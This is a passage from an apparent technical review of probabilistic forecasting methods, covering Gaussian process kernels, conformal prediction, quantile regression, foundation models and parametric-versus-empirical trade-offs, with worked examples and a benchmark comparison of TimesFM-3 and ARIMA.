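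A search can find only kernels that its building blocks allow. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) let AI coding agents write new kernels as programs. An arbitrary formula may imply a negative variance for some set of points and so be invalid as a kernel. When the agents' kernels were unrestricted, between 22% and 58% of those that passed initial numerical checks failed later checks at other scales or dimensions. Suwandi and colleagues therefore let the agents write only components, which a fixed program assembles by rules that guarantee a valid kernel. Seven runs with GPT-6 Astra found kernels that lowered the CRPS by an average of 8% relative to a Matérn kernel in one set of tests, on families of mathematical functions that the search had not used. Those tests involved predicting function values from scattered points, not extrapolating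 in time.

### Learning the kernel from many series

Another way to avoid choosing a formula is to estimate the covariances directly. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, start with S past series, or S windows cut from longer ones, all aligned to the same time scale. The prior mean m(t) is their average at time t, and the kernel is

k(t, t′) = average of [fᵢ(t) − m(t)]·[fᵢ(t′) − m(t′)] over i = 1 to S

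Conditioning this prior on the latest observations with the usual Gaussian process formulas gives the forecast. The kernel need not be stationary, so it can represent learning curves that rise quickly and then level off.

Lin and colleagues tested the empirical Gaussian process on GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark with 97 data sets and 144,000 series. They ranked 16 methods by CRPS on each data set. The empirical Gaussian process had an average rank of 7.56, compared with 8.62 for automatic ARIMA, 10.87 for a spectral mixture kernel and 12.36 for a squared exponential kernel. The best neural network trained on the same data had an average rank of 3.13. The comparison did not include pretrained foundation models. The empirical Gaussian process ranked better than ARIMA in transport, at 5.87 against 10.93, but ARIMA was well ahead in economics and finance, at 3.50 against 8.67. Average ranks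 do not show how large the differences in CRPS were, or whether either method was calibrated.

Lin and colleagues prove that, with enough past series, the method converges to the Gaussian process closest to the true process, but it can get no closer than that. On the S&P 500 share index, their forecast almost exactly matched a random walk with drift for the logarithm of the price. Unlike a GARCH model, even the Gaussian process closest to share prices does not widen its interval after a crash. Past windows also help only if the future resembles them.

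### Posteriors aimed at prediction

When the model is wrong, ordinary Bayesian updating tends to settle on the single curve that fits best overall, even if no single curve describes the data well. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) changes the score used in updating from the average of the log densities that the curves give to an observation to the logarithm of their average density.

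Suppose one curve gives half the observations a density of 0.8 and the rest 0.01, a second curve does the reverse, and a compromise curve gives every observation 0.2. The ordinary method averages the log densities, so the compromise scores higher, at −1.61 compared with −2.41 for an equal mixture of the first two curves. The new method averages each observation's density across the curves before taking the logarithm. The mixture then scores higher, because its average density is 0.405 for every observation, which has a logarithm of −0.90. A penalty for departing from the prior also affects the result in both methods.

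Lau and colleagues tested the method on simulated regressions, traffic flow at unmeasured points on San Jose freeways, and 16 standard regression data sets. None of these tests involved extrapolation in time. With 275 traffic sensors, the method improved the average log score from 1.11 to 0.89 but barely changed the predicted means. The improvement was smaller with 200 sensors, which is consistent with the model being wrong in a way that more data cannot fix. On the regression data sets, the method helped little where the ordinary model was already adequate.

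Such gains are less likely at long horizons. The method changes the distribution of the curve at the observed points, but it uses the original kernel to extend the curve beyond them. With a stationary kernel, every curve in the mixture eventually returns to the same prior mean, so far enough ahead the forecast matches the ordinary prior forecast, apart from any difference in the estimated noise.

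### Heavy tails and recalibration

Student-t noise makes a Gaussian process less sensitive to outliers, but it does not correct a wrong trend or length scale. With Gaussian noise, one extreme reading can distort the whole fitted curve, whereas with Student-t noise the model can treat that reading as an outlier. The forecast then has no closed form and needs an approximation.

A Student-t process goes further and gives all the values a joint Student-t distribution. With d degrees of freedom, the predictive mean is the same as before, but the variance is multiplied by

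(d − 2 + yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y) / (d − 2 + n)

Surprisingly large observations now widen the interval, but the formula does not give recent observations extra weight. In the earlier example of 1,000 daily returns, with d equal to 5, a single 5% fall widens the next interval by only about 1%, whether it happened yesterday or three years ago. The forecast also has d + n degrees of freedom, here 1,005, so its tails are almost those of a normal distribution.

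Recalibration keeps the fitted model and adjusts its stated distribution to match errors on held-out data. For example, if 20% of held-out outcomes fall below the stated 10% quantile, the forecaster can relabel that quantile as the 20% quantile. Pion and Vazquez develop two versions that predict each observation from all the others and divide the error by its stated standard deviation. The first fits a flexible distribution to these standardised errors. The second is a form of conformal prediction, which uses the errors themselves to set the distribution. This second version guarantees average coverage if the observations are exchangeable (their order carries no information) and the hyperparameters come from separate data. In a test with a six-dimensional function, estimating the hyperparameters from the same data reduced coverage in small samples but had almost no effect beyond about 120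 observations.

Pion and Vazquez studied noise-free interpolation, and their corrections may not carry over to forecasts. In the earlier example of an AR(1) series modelled with the wrong squared exponential kernel, if the forecaster fills a gap from the two neighbouring values, the actual error variance is 2.6 times the stated one. Ten steps beyond the data, the actual and stated variances both equal the long-run variance of 2.78, so no correction is needed. Applying the correction from the gaps there would make the interval 62% too wide. The forecaster can avoid this by measuring past forecast errors separately at each horizon, as in the empirical intervals for ARMA models.

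## What do nonparametric methods assume instead?

Nonparametric methods take the shape of a predictive distribution from data rather than from a formula such as the normal density. They assume that some set of past errors, past values or other series is representative of the next outcome. This assumption is often weaker than a parametric one, but it also fails if the process changes.

### Intervals from past errors

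The empirical intervals of Lee and Scholtes, described earlier, add quantiles of a model's past out-of-sample errors to its next point forecast. They do not require the model to be correct, but they assume that the next error comes from the same distribution as the past errors. *Empirical prediction intervals for additive Holt–Winters methods under misspecification* (Yang, Tang and Yau, 2024) covers a class of methods that includes exponential smoothing with a trend and a seasonal pattern. The usual intervals for this type of smoothing are theoretically justified for only a few seasonal ARIMA processes. Yang and colleagues prove that empirical intervals approach their nominal coverage under mild conditions, even if the model is misspecified.

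The forecaster can build a whole distribution by drawing past errors at random and adding each one to the point forecast. Besher and colleagues describe a refinement for solar radiation, where some conditions produce larger errors than others. The forecaster groups past errors by the variables that affect their spread, then draws only from the group that matches the coming period. Each group contains fewer errors than the full record, so estimates of the extreme quantiles are less certain.

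Forecast errors are also scarce at long horizons. *A Quantile Regression Approach to Generating Prediction Intervals* fits each error quantile as a function of the horizon, so errors at nine and eleven steps also help set the interval at ten. This adds an assumption about how the quantiles change with the horizon.

### Quantile regression

Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. It estimates a quantile directly from known inputs. Suppose the baker thinks that demand depends on temperature and wants tomorrow's 93% quantile:

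1. Write the quantile as a + b × temperature.
2. Choose a and b to minimise the total pinball loss at level 0.93 over past days.
3. Insert tomorrow's expected temperature.

Raising the line by one bagel adds 0.07 to the loss for each past day with demand below the line and subtracts 0.93 for each day with demand above it. These changes balance when 93% of the days lie below the line, so the loss is smallest at the 0.93 quantile.

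The method doesn't assume a particular error distribution, and it allows the spread of demand to change with temperature. But it does assume that each quantile is a straight-line function of temperature. Lines fitted separately can also cross, giving contradictory quantiles. If the 90% quantile is 500 + 10 × temperature and the 95% quantile is 560 + 7 × temperature, then at 25 degrees the 90% quantile is 750 and the 95% quantile is only 735.

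### Reweighted past observations

A simpler idea is to forecast by redrawing past values. Rangapuram, Gasthaus and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Non-Parametric Time Series Forecaster*, call their version NPTS. To forecast the value at time T, it works as follows:

1. Give each past time t a weight exp(−λ·(T − t)), and scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Draw a past time with these probabilities, and take the value observed then as one possible outcome.
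3. Repeat the draw many times to build up the predictive distribution.
4. For the next step ahead, add each drawn value to the history and draw again.

With λ = 0.1 and a long record, the latest value has a 9.5% probability, and the last 30 together have 95%. With λ = 0, every past value is equally likely, which gives the climatological forecast. A seasonal variant measures distance by features such as the day of the week, so a forecast for Monday draws mostly on past Mondays.

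NPTS assumes that the next value will repeat an earlier one, and that recency or season determines which. Its forecasts stay within the observed range, which prevents absurd values but also rules out new highs or lows. If a shop's sales grow by ten units every month, every forecast will be too low unless the forecaster first differences the series and samples from past changes instead.

DeepNPTS replaces the fixed weights with a neural network that takes recent values and features such as the hour of the day, and outputs a probability for each past time. Rangapuram and colleagues train it on many series at once, using a discrete version of the CRPS. The method therefore also assumes that a weighting rule learned from the whole collection suits each series. Learned weights can improve the score and still harm calibration. In *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal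 Seasonal Pools* (Manokhin, 2026), DeepNPTS had a better average CRPS rank than NPTS on six data sets, but its 95% intervals covered only 66% of outcomes, compared with 95% for NPTS.

Manokhin's own method combines redrawn values with past errors. When there is enough seasonal data, about half the draws are past values from the same season, with recent values more likely to be chosen. The rest start from last season's value and add a randomly chosen past change between one season and the next, so these draws can fall outside the observed range.

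### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed, turns past errors into intervals with a coverage guarantee for any sample size. The split version is the simplest. Let α now be the target miss rate, so that α = 0.1 for a 90% interval:

1. Divide the record into a training part and a calibration part with n observations.
2. Fit any model to the training part, and record its absolute errors on the calibration part.
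3. Sort these errors and take the one with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add this error to the next point forecast and subtract it to get the interval's limits.

With 99 calibration errors and a 90% target, the forecaster takes the 90th smallest error. If the data are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has exactly a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. A poor model widens the interval but doesn't change its coverage. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration errors; with fewer, the interval is infinite.

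The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so any particular set may produce an interval that is too wide or too narrow. With 99 independent errors, the coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

The basic interval has the same width every time, but a variant lets the width vary with the inputs and keeps the same guarantee. It starts from the lower and upper limits of a quantile regression and records how far each calibration outcome falls outside them, using negative distances for outcomes inside. The forecaster then moves both limits outwards by the appropriate quantile of these distances. If the fitted limits are 340 and 660 bagels and that quantile is 15, the interval becomes 325 to 675.

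### Why time order breaks the guarantee

Time series are rarely exchangeable. The new observation comes last, so a trend or gradual change can make its error systematically larger than earlier errors. Dependence can also make an interval too narrow on a given day. In the earlier GARCH example, a long record of returns would give a 90% interval of about ±1.6%, but the day after the 5% fall, when volatility is 1.71%, that interval covers only about two-thirds of outcomes.

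Split conformal prediction still often works on time series. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why. They simulated errors that each combined the latest t + 1 random shocks, so that errors more than t steps apart were independent. The loss of coverage appeared proportional to t/n. They then proved a bound of order t/n for stationary processes whose dependence fades over time, including cases where the model uses past values as inputs. The best previous bound was of order √(t/n). With t = 10 and n = 1,000, the old bound is 10% and the new one is 1%, ignoring constants. These results concern coverage averaged over calm and turbulent periods, so coverage can still be poor after a crash.

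If the process drifts, the forecaster can give recent errors more weight. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove that with weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance,

coverage lost ≤ Σ wᵢ·dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole record would change if we swapped observation i with the new one. It is 0 for exchangeable data and never exceeds 1.

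Suppose the observations are independent but their distribution changed abruptly 100 days ago, and the calibration set covers 500 days. Then dᵢ is 0 for the latest 100 days and may be close to 1 for the other 400. With equal weights, the bound is 80%, which is useless. If the latest day has a weight of 0.97 and each earlier day has 0.97 times the weight of the day after it, the bound falls to 4.6%. But these weights add up to only about 32, as if there were far fewer observations. The method also assigns a share of the total weight, 1/(1 + Σ wᵢ), to an infinitely large error. Here that share is 3%, so any interval with a target coverage above 97% would be infinite.

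In an experiment on Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a substantial stretch of time, while that of the weighted intervals stayed close to 90%. The forecaster still has to choose weights that suit the speed of the drift, which is unknown.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the process changes. Their method, ACI, widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a hit. On day t it uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of past errors, and then updates the level:

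αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ·(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each hit raises the level by 0.001 and each miss lowers it by 0.009, so nine hits offset one miss. Starting from α₁ = 0.1:

| Outcomes so far | Level αₜ | Next interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 90% |
| One miss | 0.091 | 90.9% |
| One miss, then nine hits | 0.100 | 90% |
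| Twelve misses in a row | −0.008 | Infinite |
| 900 hits in a row | 1.000 | Empty |

For nine days after twelve misses in a row, the method would give infinite intervals, which cannot miss, until the level rose above zero again. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series (2022)* notes that ACI often produces infinite intervals in practice. ACI can also produce empty intervals, which always miss.

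These extremes are what make the guarantee possible. Adding up the updates over T days gives

αₜ₊₁ (at t = T) = 0.1 + 0.01 × (0.1·T − number of misses)

The level never falls below −0.01, because misses stop once it reaches zero. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) points out that the number of misses in T days is therefore at most 0.1·T + 11. Gibbs and Candès show that the miss rate is within 91/T of the target, above or below. Together, the two results put the miss rate between 0.9% and 11.1% after 1,000 days, and between 9.1% and 10.1% after 10,000. Both bounds hold for every possible sequence of outcomes.

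*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction (2026)* stresses that correct long-run coverage ensures neither reliable coverage at any individual time nor informative intervals. A forecaster could achieve exactly 90% coverage without looking at the data by giving an infinite interval on nine days out of every ten and an empty one on the tenth.

ACI does better than that if the underlying forecasts are reasonable. Gibbs and Candès applied it to daily squared share returns, using a GARCH model refitted to the latest 1,250 days and a step size of 0.005, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, intervals with a fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance. They tested twelve shares and highlight four on which the fixed level clearly failed, but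 they report that ACI performed well on all twelve.

A larger step size adapts faster but makes the intervals fluctuate more, even when nothing has changed. Some of this fluctuation is unavoidable. Suppose a forecaster gives the correct 90% interval on 10,000 independent days. The number of misses has a standard deviation of 30, so it exceeds 1,011 about a third of the time. ACI with a step size of 0.01 never allows more than 1,011 misses, so it must sometimes depart from the correct interval. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove that any method must lose some accuracy on independent data if it keeps the average miss rate within a margin of its target that shrinks faster than 1/√T. With a looser margin, a method can match the accuracy of split conformal prediction on independent data, up to a constant factor, and still guarantee long-run coverage on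 any sequence. Shrinking the step size over time, as *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proposes, also combines long-run coverage with convergence on independent data, but Gui and colleagues show that it converges more slowly than the best possible method.

### Coverage on a given day

No method can guarantee coverage on a particular day if the process may change without warning. Fang proves that for any procedure with bounded intervals, some possible shift would almost certainly put the next outcome outside the interval, because the forecaster sets the interval before seeing any sign of the shift. Fang therefore aims to control the average of the true daily miss probabilities, with high confidence at every time. With a 10% target, one certain miss in the first nine days would push the average above 10%, so the intervals for those days almost always have to be infinite.

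A separate limit applies even if nothing changes over time. Marginal coverage is an average over all circumstances, whereas conditional coverage must hold for each value of the inputs. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out that 95% intervals could be right for 95% of patients overall but never right for patients under 25. Earlier work by Vovk, and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that an interval with conditional coverage under every possible distribution must have infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuous input. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same kind of limit with a different argument.

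In the baker's records, a temperature of exactly 21.374 degrees will probably never occur twice, so no amount of data can rule out that demand behaves differently there. Assuming that demand changes smoothly with temperature would solve the problem, but the method would then no longer be free of assumptions.

Relaxing the requirement helps little. Barber and colleagues asked for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. They proved that the intervals must be essentially as wide as 99.5% marginal intervals, because the groups can be arbitrary. A forecaster can achieve coverage for a limited set of groups chosen in advance. In the earlier electricity example, where the intervals covered only 40% of outcomes on public holidays, the forecaster could calibrate the holiday intervals using only errors from past holidays. With ten holidays a year, a 95% interval would need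 about two years of data, and would be valid if the holidays were exchangeable.

### Networks trained on many series

A neural network can learn how the predictive distribution depends on the past without a fixed equation, but a single series often contains too little data for this, so forecasters train one network on many series. Some of these networks, such as DeepAR, process a series step by step and output the parameters of a chosen distribution. If that distribution is normal, the 1% quantile is always 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, however flexible the network is. Networks in the MQ-RNN family instead output quantiles directly and are trained on pinball loss.

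Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz avoid assuming a named distribution in another way, even for a single series. Their generator network takes recent values and random numbers and produces a possible next value. A second network learns to distinguish these values from real ones, and the generator learns to make them harder to tell apart. After training, new random numbers give new draws from the predictive distribution. They prove the method is consistent if dependence in the series is weak enough, so the method still needs the past to be representative of the future.

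Foundation models extend training to a large, varied collection of series, and then forecast new series without refitting. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, describe a typical design:

1. Standardise the series using its own mean and standard deviation, and compress extreme values.
2. Cut the history into patches of 32 consecutive time steps, and convert each patch into a vector.
3. Pass the vectors through a transformer, a network whose attention layers combine information from different patches. In t0, other layers combine information from related series, such as temperature.
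4. Convert the output into quantiles for each future step, in the original units.

A patch is like a token, the unit of text in a language model, except that it contains continuous values. The first version of Chronos, another Amazon model, used discrete tokens. It rounded each scaled value to one of a few thousand levels and predicted the next level much as a language model predicts the next word.

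During pretraining, the network receives the first part of a series and forecasts the rest, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. The training collection usually mixes public data with artificial series. Many developers generate some of the artificial series from Gaussian processes with combined kernels, so parametric models help determine what a foundation model learns.

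Meyer and colleagues report that most current models output quantiles at fixed levels. A model trained on levels from 10% to 90% does not directly provide a 1% VaR. The shop that orders for two days at once also needs the joint distribution across both days, which separate quantiles for each day leave out. Other models output a parametric distribution, from which the forecaster can draw whole paths. Salesforce's Moirai uses a mixture of several named distributions, including a Student-t. The mixture can be skewed or have two peaks, but its tails still depend on its components.

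All these networks assume that the new series resembles those in the training collection. The network's weights stay fixed, and the new history enters only as an input. If most training series with six months of rapid growth then levelled off, the network will probably forecast the same for a new product, even one that will keep growing for years. Training minimises the average loss over the collection, so the forecast quantiles can be right on average across series with similar inputs, while the intervals between them are too narrow for some series and too wide for others. Forecasting earlier parts of the new series can reveal such errors if those observations were not in the training data.

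### ARMA dependence with a free marginal distribution

A forecaster can also keep a parametric model for the dependence and let the data determine the distribution of the values. A copula makes this separation possible. It is the joint distribution of several variables after the conversion of each one to its quantile level, a number between 0 and 1. With normal dependence and an AR(1), the steps are:

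1. Estimate the marginal distribution F, the long-run distribution of the values, for example from the historical record.
2. Convert each observation x(t) into a normal score z(t) = Φ⁻¹(F(x(t))).
3. Fit an AR(1) to the scores and forecast the next score.
4. Convert the quantiles of that forecast back to the original scale through F⁻¹.

Suppose φ is 0.8 and today's river flow is at its 90% quantile, a score of 1.28. Tomorrow's score has mean 1.03 and standard deviation 0.6, so its 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 2.20. These limits correspond to the 44% and 98.6% quantiles of the historical flows. If the flows are lognormal with a median of 100 and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the interval for tomorrow's flow is 86 to 903. After a day at the 10% quantile, it would be 11 to 116. An ordinary AR(1) on the raw flows would give both intervals the same width. An AR(1) on the logarithms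 would give the same intervals as the copula method here, but the copula method works for any continuous marginal distribution.

Bladt, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric and parametric distributional forecasting of univariate time series using non-Gaussian ARMA*, extend this to general and seasonal ARMA models and allow non-normal dependence. They start from the partial autocorrelations ρₖ that an ARMA model implies at each lag k, and convert them into Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends only on ranks:

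τₖ = (2/π)·arcsin(ρₖ)

For the AR(1) with φ = 0.8, τ₁ is 0.59 and the other τₖ are zero. Bladt and colleagues then replace the normal copula at each lag with another copula with the same τₖ. The model has no extra ARMA coefficients, but very high values, for example, can now cluster more strongly than very low ones.

This design still assumes stationarity and a suitable copula family. It is also intended mainly for monotonic dependence, where a higher value today consistently makes higher values tomorrow either more or less likely. Share returns do not fit this pattern, because a large fall can precede another large fall or a large rise. Bladt and colleagues therefore apply the method to the absolute values of daily Nasdaq index returns.

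The marginal distribution can be empirical or parametric. If it is empirical and unsmoothed, as in NPTS, the forecast cannot exceed the highest value on record, so an engineer designing a flood barrier would still need a parametric tail.

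## When does a correct parametric form help, and what does a wrong one cost?

A correct parametric form reduces estimation error, because every observation helps estimate the few parameters that determine the whole distribution. A wrong form adds an error that more data cannot remove. The length of the record determines which effect is larger.

### One quantile estimated two ways

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the 1% quantile of daily returns from n independent days, and the returns have a standard deviation of 1. It could fit a normal distribution and take the sample mean minus 2.33 sample standard deviations, or it could use the empirical quantile, the value that 1% of the observed returns fall below. Both estimates vary from sample to sample, and Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, calls this variation the risk in Value-at-Risk itself.

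If the returns are normal, the sample mean has variance 1/n and the sample standard deviation has variance 1/(2n). The normal formula multiplies the latter by 2.33², or 5.4, so its total variance is about 3.7/n. For the empirical quantile at level p, Dowd and Cotter (2007), in *Evaluating the Precision of Estimators of Quantile-Based Risk Measures*, quote the large-sample result

variance = p(1 − p) / (n·f(q)²)

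where f(q) is the density at the true quantile. For a normal distribution that density is 0.0267, which gives a variance of 13.9/n. The normal formula therefore has about a quarter of the variance, and the empirical quantile needs almost four times as many days to be equally precise.

Now let the returns follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. The true quantile is −2.61, but the normal formula converges to −2.33, so it is off by 0.28. Heavy tails also make both estimates noisier. The distribution has a kurtosis of 9, which raises the variance of the sample standard deviation to 2/n and that of the normal formula to 11.8/n. The density at the true quantile is only 0.0141, so the empirical quantile has a variance of 49.9/n. Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared errors:

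normal formula: 0.28² + 11.8/n

empirical quantile: 49.9/n

These are equal at about 485 days, or nearly two years of trading. The square roots of the expected squared errors are:

| Days | Normal returns: normal formula | Normal returns: empirical quantile | Student-t returns: normal formula | Student-t returns: empirical quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
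| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The crossover at 485 days is a rough guide, because a record of that length has about five returns beyond the 1% quantile. Given 500 returns, software may use either the fifth or the sixth worst as the estimate. With Student-t returns, the two differ by 0.14 on average, half the bias of the normal formula, and the choice between them can move the crossover by a hundred days or more.

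The errors are also skewed, which the large-sample formula doesn't show. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, simulated 20 million samples of 300 days from a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The middle 99% of empirical quantiles ran from 0.72 to 1.70 times the true value, whereas a normal approximation based on the formula would give 0.60 to 1.40. Dowd and Cotter found skewed estimates even with normal returns and warn against relying on the normal approximation at the sample sizes banks use.

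Two methods with equal squared errors can still differ in how well they serve a bank. As in the earlier GARCH example, losses exceed the normal formula's 1% VaR on about 1.5% of days, however long the record. The empirical quantile can do as badly in a single unlucky sample, but its errors shrink as data accumulate. Danielsson and Zhou calculate that with 1,000 days of data, losses would exceed an estimate at the low end of the quantile's 95% range on about 1.6% of days.

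### The same trade-off at longer horizons

*Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and Abdallah, 2025) similarly divides expected forecast error into irreducible noise, a structural gap due to the model's form, and the variance from estimating the model.

A forecaster can forecast h steps ahead recursively, by applying a one-step model h times as ARMA models do, or directly, by regressing the value h steps ahead on current values. According to the review article *Forecasting*, the recursive method has more efficient estimates if a linear model is correct, but the direct method is more robust if the model is wrong.

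A correct parametric form can reduce estimation variance. If the data follow an AR(1) with φ = 0.8, the correct weight on the latest value in a ten-step forecast is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The recursive method uses the AR(1) form to estimate this weight, by estimating φ and raising it to the tenth power. In large samples, a direct regression of the value ten steps ahead on the latest value estimates the same weight with more than six times the variance.

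If the readings also contain measurement noise with the same variance as the innovations, an AR(1) is the wrong model for them. The fitted one-step weight falls to 0.59, so the recursive method's five-step weight is 0.59⁵, or 0.07. A direct regression would give 0.24, the best weight for a forecast that uses only the latest reading. The error in the recursive weight raises the expected squared error by only about 3%, because most of the five-step error is unavoidable. By the large-sample formulas, the direct method's extra estimation variance adds more than that 3% until the record has about 70 observations.

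Green and colleagues show that when the model is nonlinear, recursive forecasts can have lower bias and higher variance than direct ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. This can happen because applying a nonlinear model repeatedly can produce more complicated forecasts than applying it once.

Statistical learning theory can bound the expected loss of a model with the wrong form without identifying the true one. In *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting*, McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2016) prove that, with high probability, a model's expected loss on new data is at most its in-sample loss inflated by a term that grows with the model's complexity and shrinks with the amount of data. The result covers autoregressive, state-space and GARCH models even when they are misspecified. But it requires a stationary series whose distant values are nearly independent, so it does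 not hold across a structural break. Because the observations are dependent, n of them count as fewer than n in the bound.

For volatility, how much a wrong model worsens forecasts depends strongly on the horizon. Lux and Morales-Arias (2010), in *Relative Forecasting Performance of Volatility Models*, simulated returns from four models, with parameters based on 48 national share indices, and forecast each simulated series with all four. The models were GARCH, long-memory GARCH, stochastic volatility, and a Markov-switching multifractal model, in which volatility is a product of components that change at random, some often and some rarely.

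GARCH gave good VaR forecasts at short horizons whichever process had generated the data, but much worse ones at long horizons. Among models that differed from the true process, the multifractal model was generally the best. Using estimated instead of true parameters usually worsened the forecasts, but the results were qualitatively similar for most models. With at least 2,500 observations for estimation, the choice of model form mattered more than errors in the estimated parameters.

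### Nine known processes

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, ran a much broader test that included a foundation model. They simulated 200 series for each combination of nine processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200), giving 36 scenarios and 7,200 series. Each series had a further 12 values to forecast. The foundation model was TimesFM-3, a network with 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026. It could not have been trained on the series, because they were created for the experiment.

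Its competitors were automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing, Theta (a simple method that won the M3 competition), the average of those three, and a seasonal naive forecast that repeats the last cycle. The classical methods received the true seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers. The table gives the mean MASE of ARIMA and TimesFM-3 at the shortest and longest lengths:

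| Process | ARIMA, 24 values | TimesFM-3, 24 values | ARIMA, 200 values | TimesFM-3, 200 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 5.28 | 4.66 | 4.20 | 4.30 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2.28 | 1.32 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| Seasonal exponential smoothing | 1.57 | 1.15 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Level with a sudden break | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
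| Logistic growth | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Intermittent demand | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| AR(1) with GARCH errors | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 1.20 |

No method won overall. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 scenarios, ARIMA in 10 and the other classical methods in the remaining 10. In direct comparisons, TimesFM-3 was significantly better than ARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in 9. It beat each of the other methods far more often than it lost.

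Before making any forecasts, Ebrahim and colleagues had fixed five hypotheses, and none survived without qualification:

- They expected a correctly specified classical model to win on the first five processes, most clearly with 24 observations. At that length, TimesFM-3 usually did better.
- They expected TimesFM-3 to beat every classical method on breaks, logistic growth and intermittent demand. It did so only in some of those scenarios.
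- With GARCH errors, they expected equal point forecasts and classical intervals that were too narrow. The point forecasts were about equal, but only ARIMA's intervals were too narrow.
- They expected the average of three methods to beat each classical method. ARIMA alone was better.
- They expected all the 80% intervals to be too narrow, with TimesFM-3's getting worse as the horizon grew. Its average coverage was close to 80% and did not fall within 12 steps.

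### A correct form that the data cannot support

The benefit of the right form is clearest for the seasonal processes. On seasonal ARIMA data with at least four yearly cycles, ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. On seasonal exponential smoothing data of the same lengths, it was 4% to 12% lower.

With only two seasonal cycles of data, automatic exponential smoothing forecast badly even when a seasonal exponential smoothing process had generated the series. Its MASE was 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. It did not choose a seasonal model for any of the 200 series. Automatic ARIMA also chose no seasonal models at that length, for series from either seasonal process. The standard R software failed in the same way. The seasonal naive forecast did well because it uses the known period without estimating anything.

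To separate the error from choosing the orders from the error from estimating the coefficients, Ebrahim and colleagues also gave an ARIMA model the true orders and let it estimate only the parameters. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, automatic selection raised the error by 10% to 14% above this benchmark. On the AR(1), the MASE was 1.35 with known orders, 1.42 for TimesFM-3 and 1.49 for automatic ARIMA. The ARIMA with known orders beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 scenarios, although most of its fits to the seasonal process with two cycles did not converge. A correct form therefore helps on short series, but a forecaster who has to find it from the same data may lose the benefit.

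TimesFM-3's main strength was avoiding very bad results. Its error was at most 1.31 times the best method's in any scenario, while ARIMA's reached 2.22 times and exponential smoothing's 3.50 times. Without the two-cycle scenarios, ARIMA's worst ratio was 1.62. Four other foundation models had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, so the result does not extend to foundation models in general.

These ratios also depend on the benchmark. Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the study with random parameters, and in one version the classical methods had to test for seasonality instead of being given the period. The worst ratios of ARIMA and TimesFM-3 were then almost equal, at 1.58 and 1.55. This happened because the seasonal naive forecast, no longer given the period, stopped being the best method with two cycles, not because ARIMA improved.

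Heavy-tailed noise barely changed the results. Outliers reduced ARIMA's lead on seasonal ARIMA data, leaving it ahead at only two of the three longer lengths.

### What happened to the intervals

TimesFM-3 outputs nothing beyond the 10% and 90% quantiles, so 80% intervals were the widest available for comparison. Averaged over the processes, its coverage was between 80% and 83% at every length. The classical intervals covered too little with 24 observations and reached or exceeded 80% from 96 onwards. Coverage by process, averaged over the four lengths, was less even:

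| Process | TimesFM-3 | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| ARMA(1,1) | 82% | 77% | 87% |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 70% | 71% | 62% |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 85% | 76% | 66% |
| Seasonal exponential smoothing | 82% | 72% | 69% |
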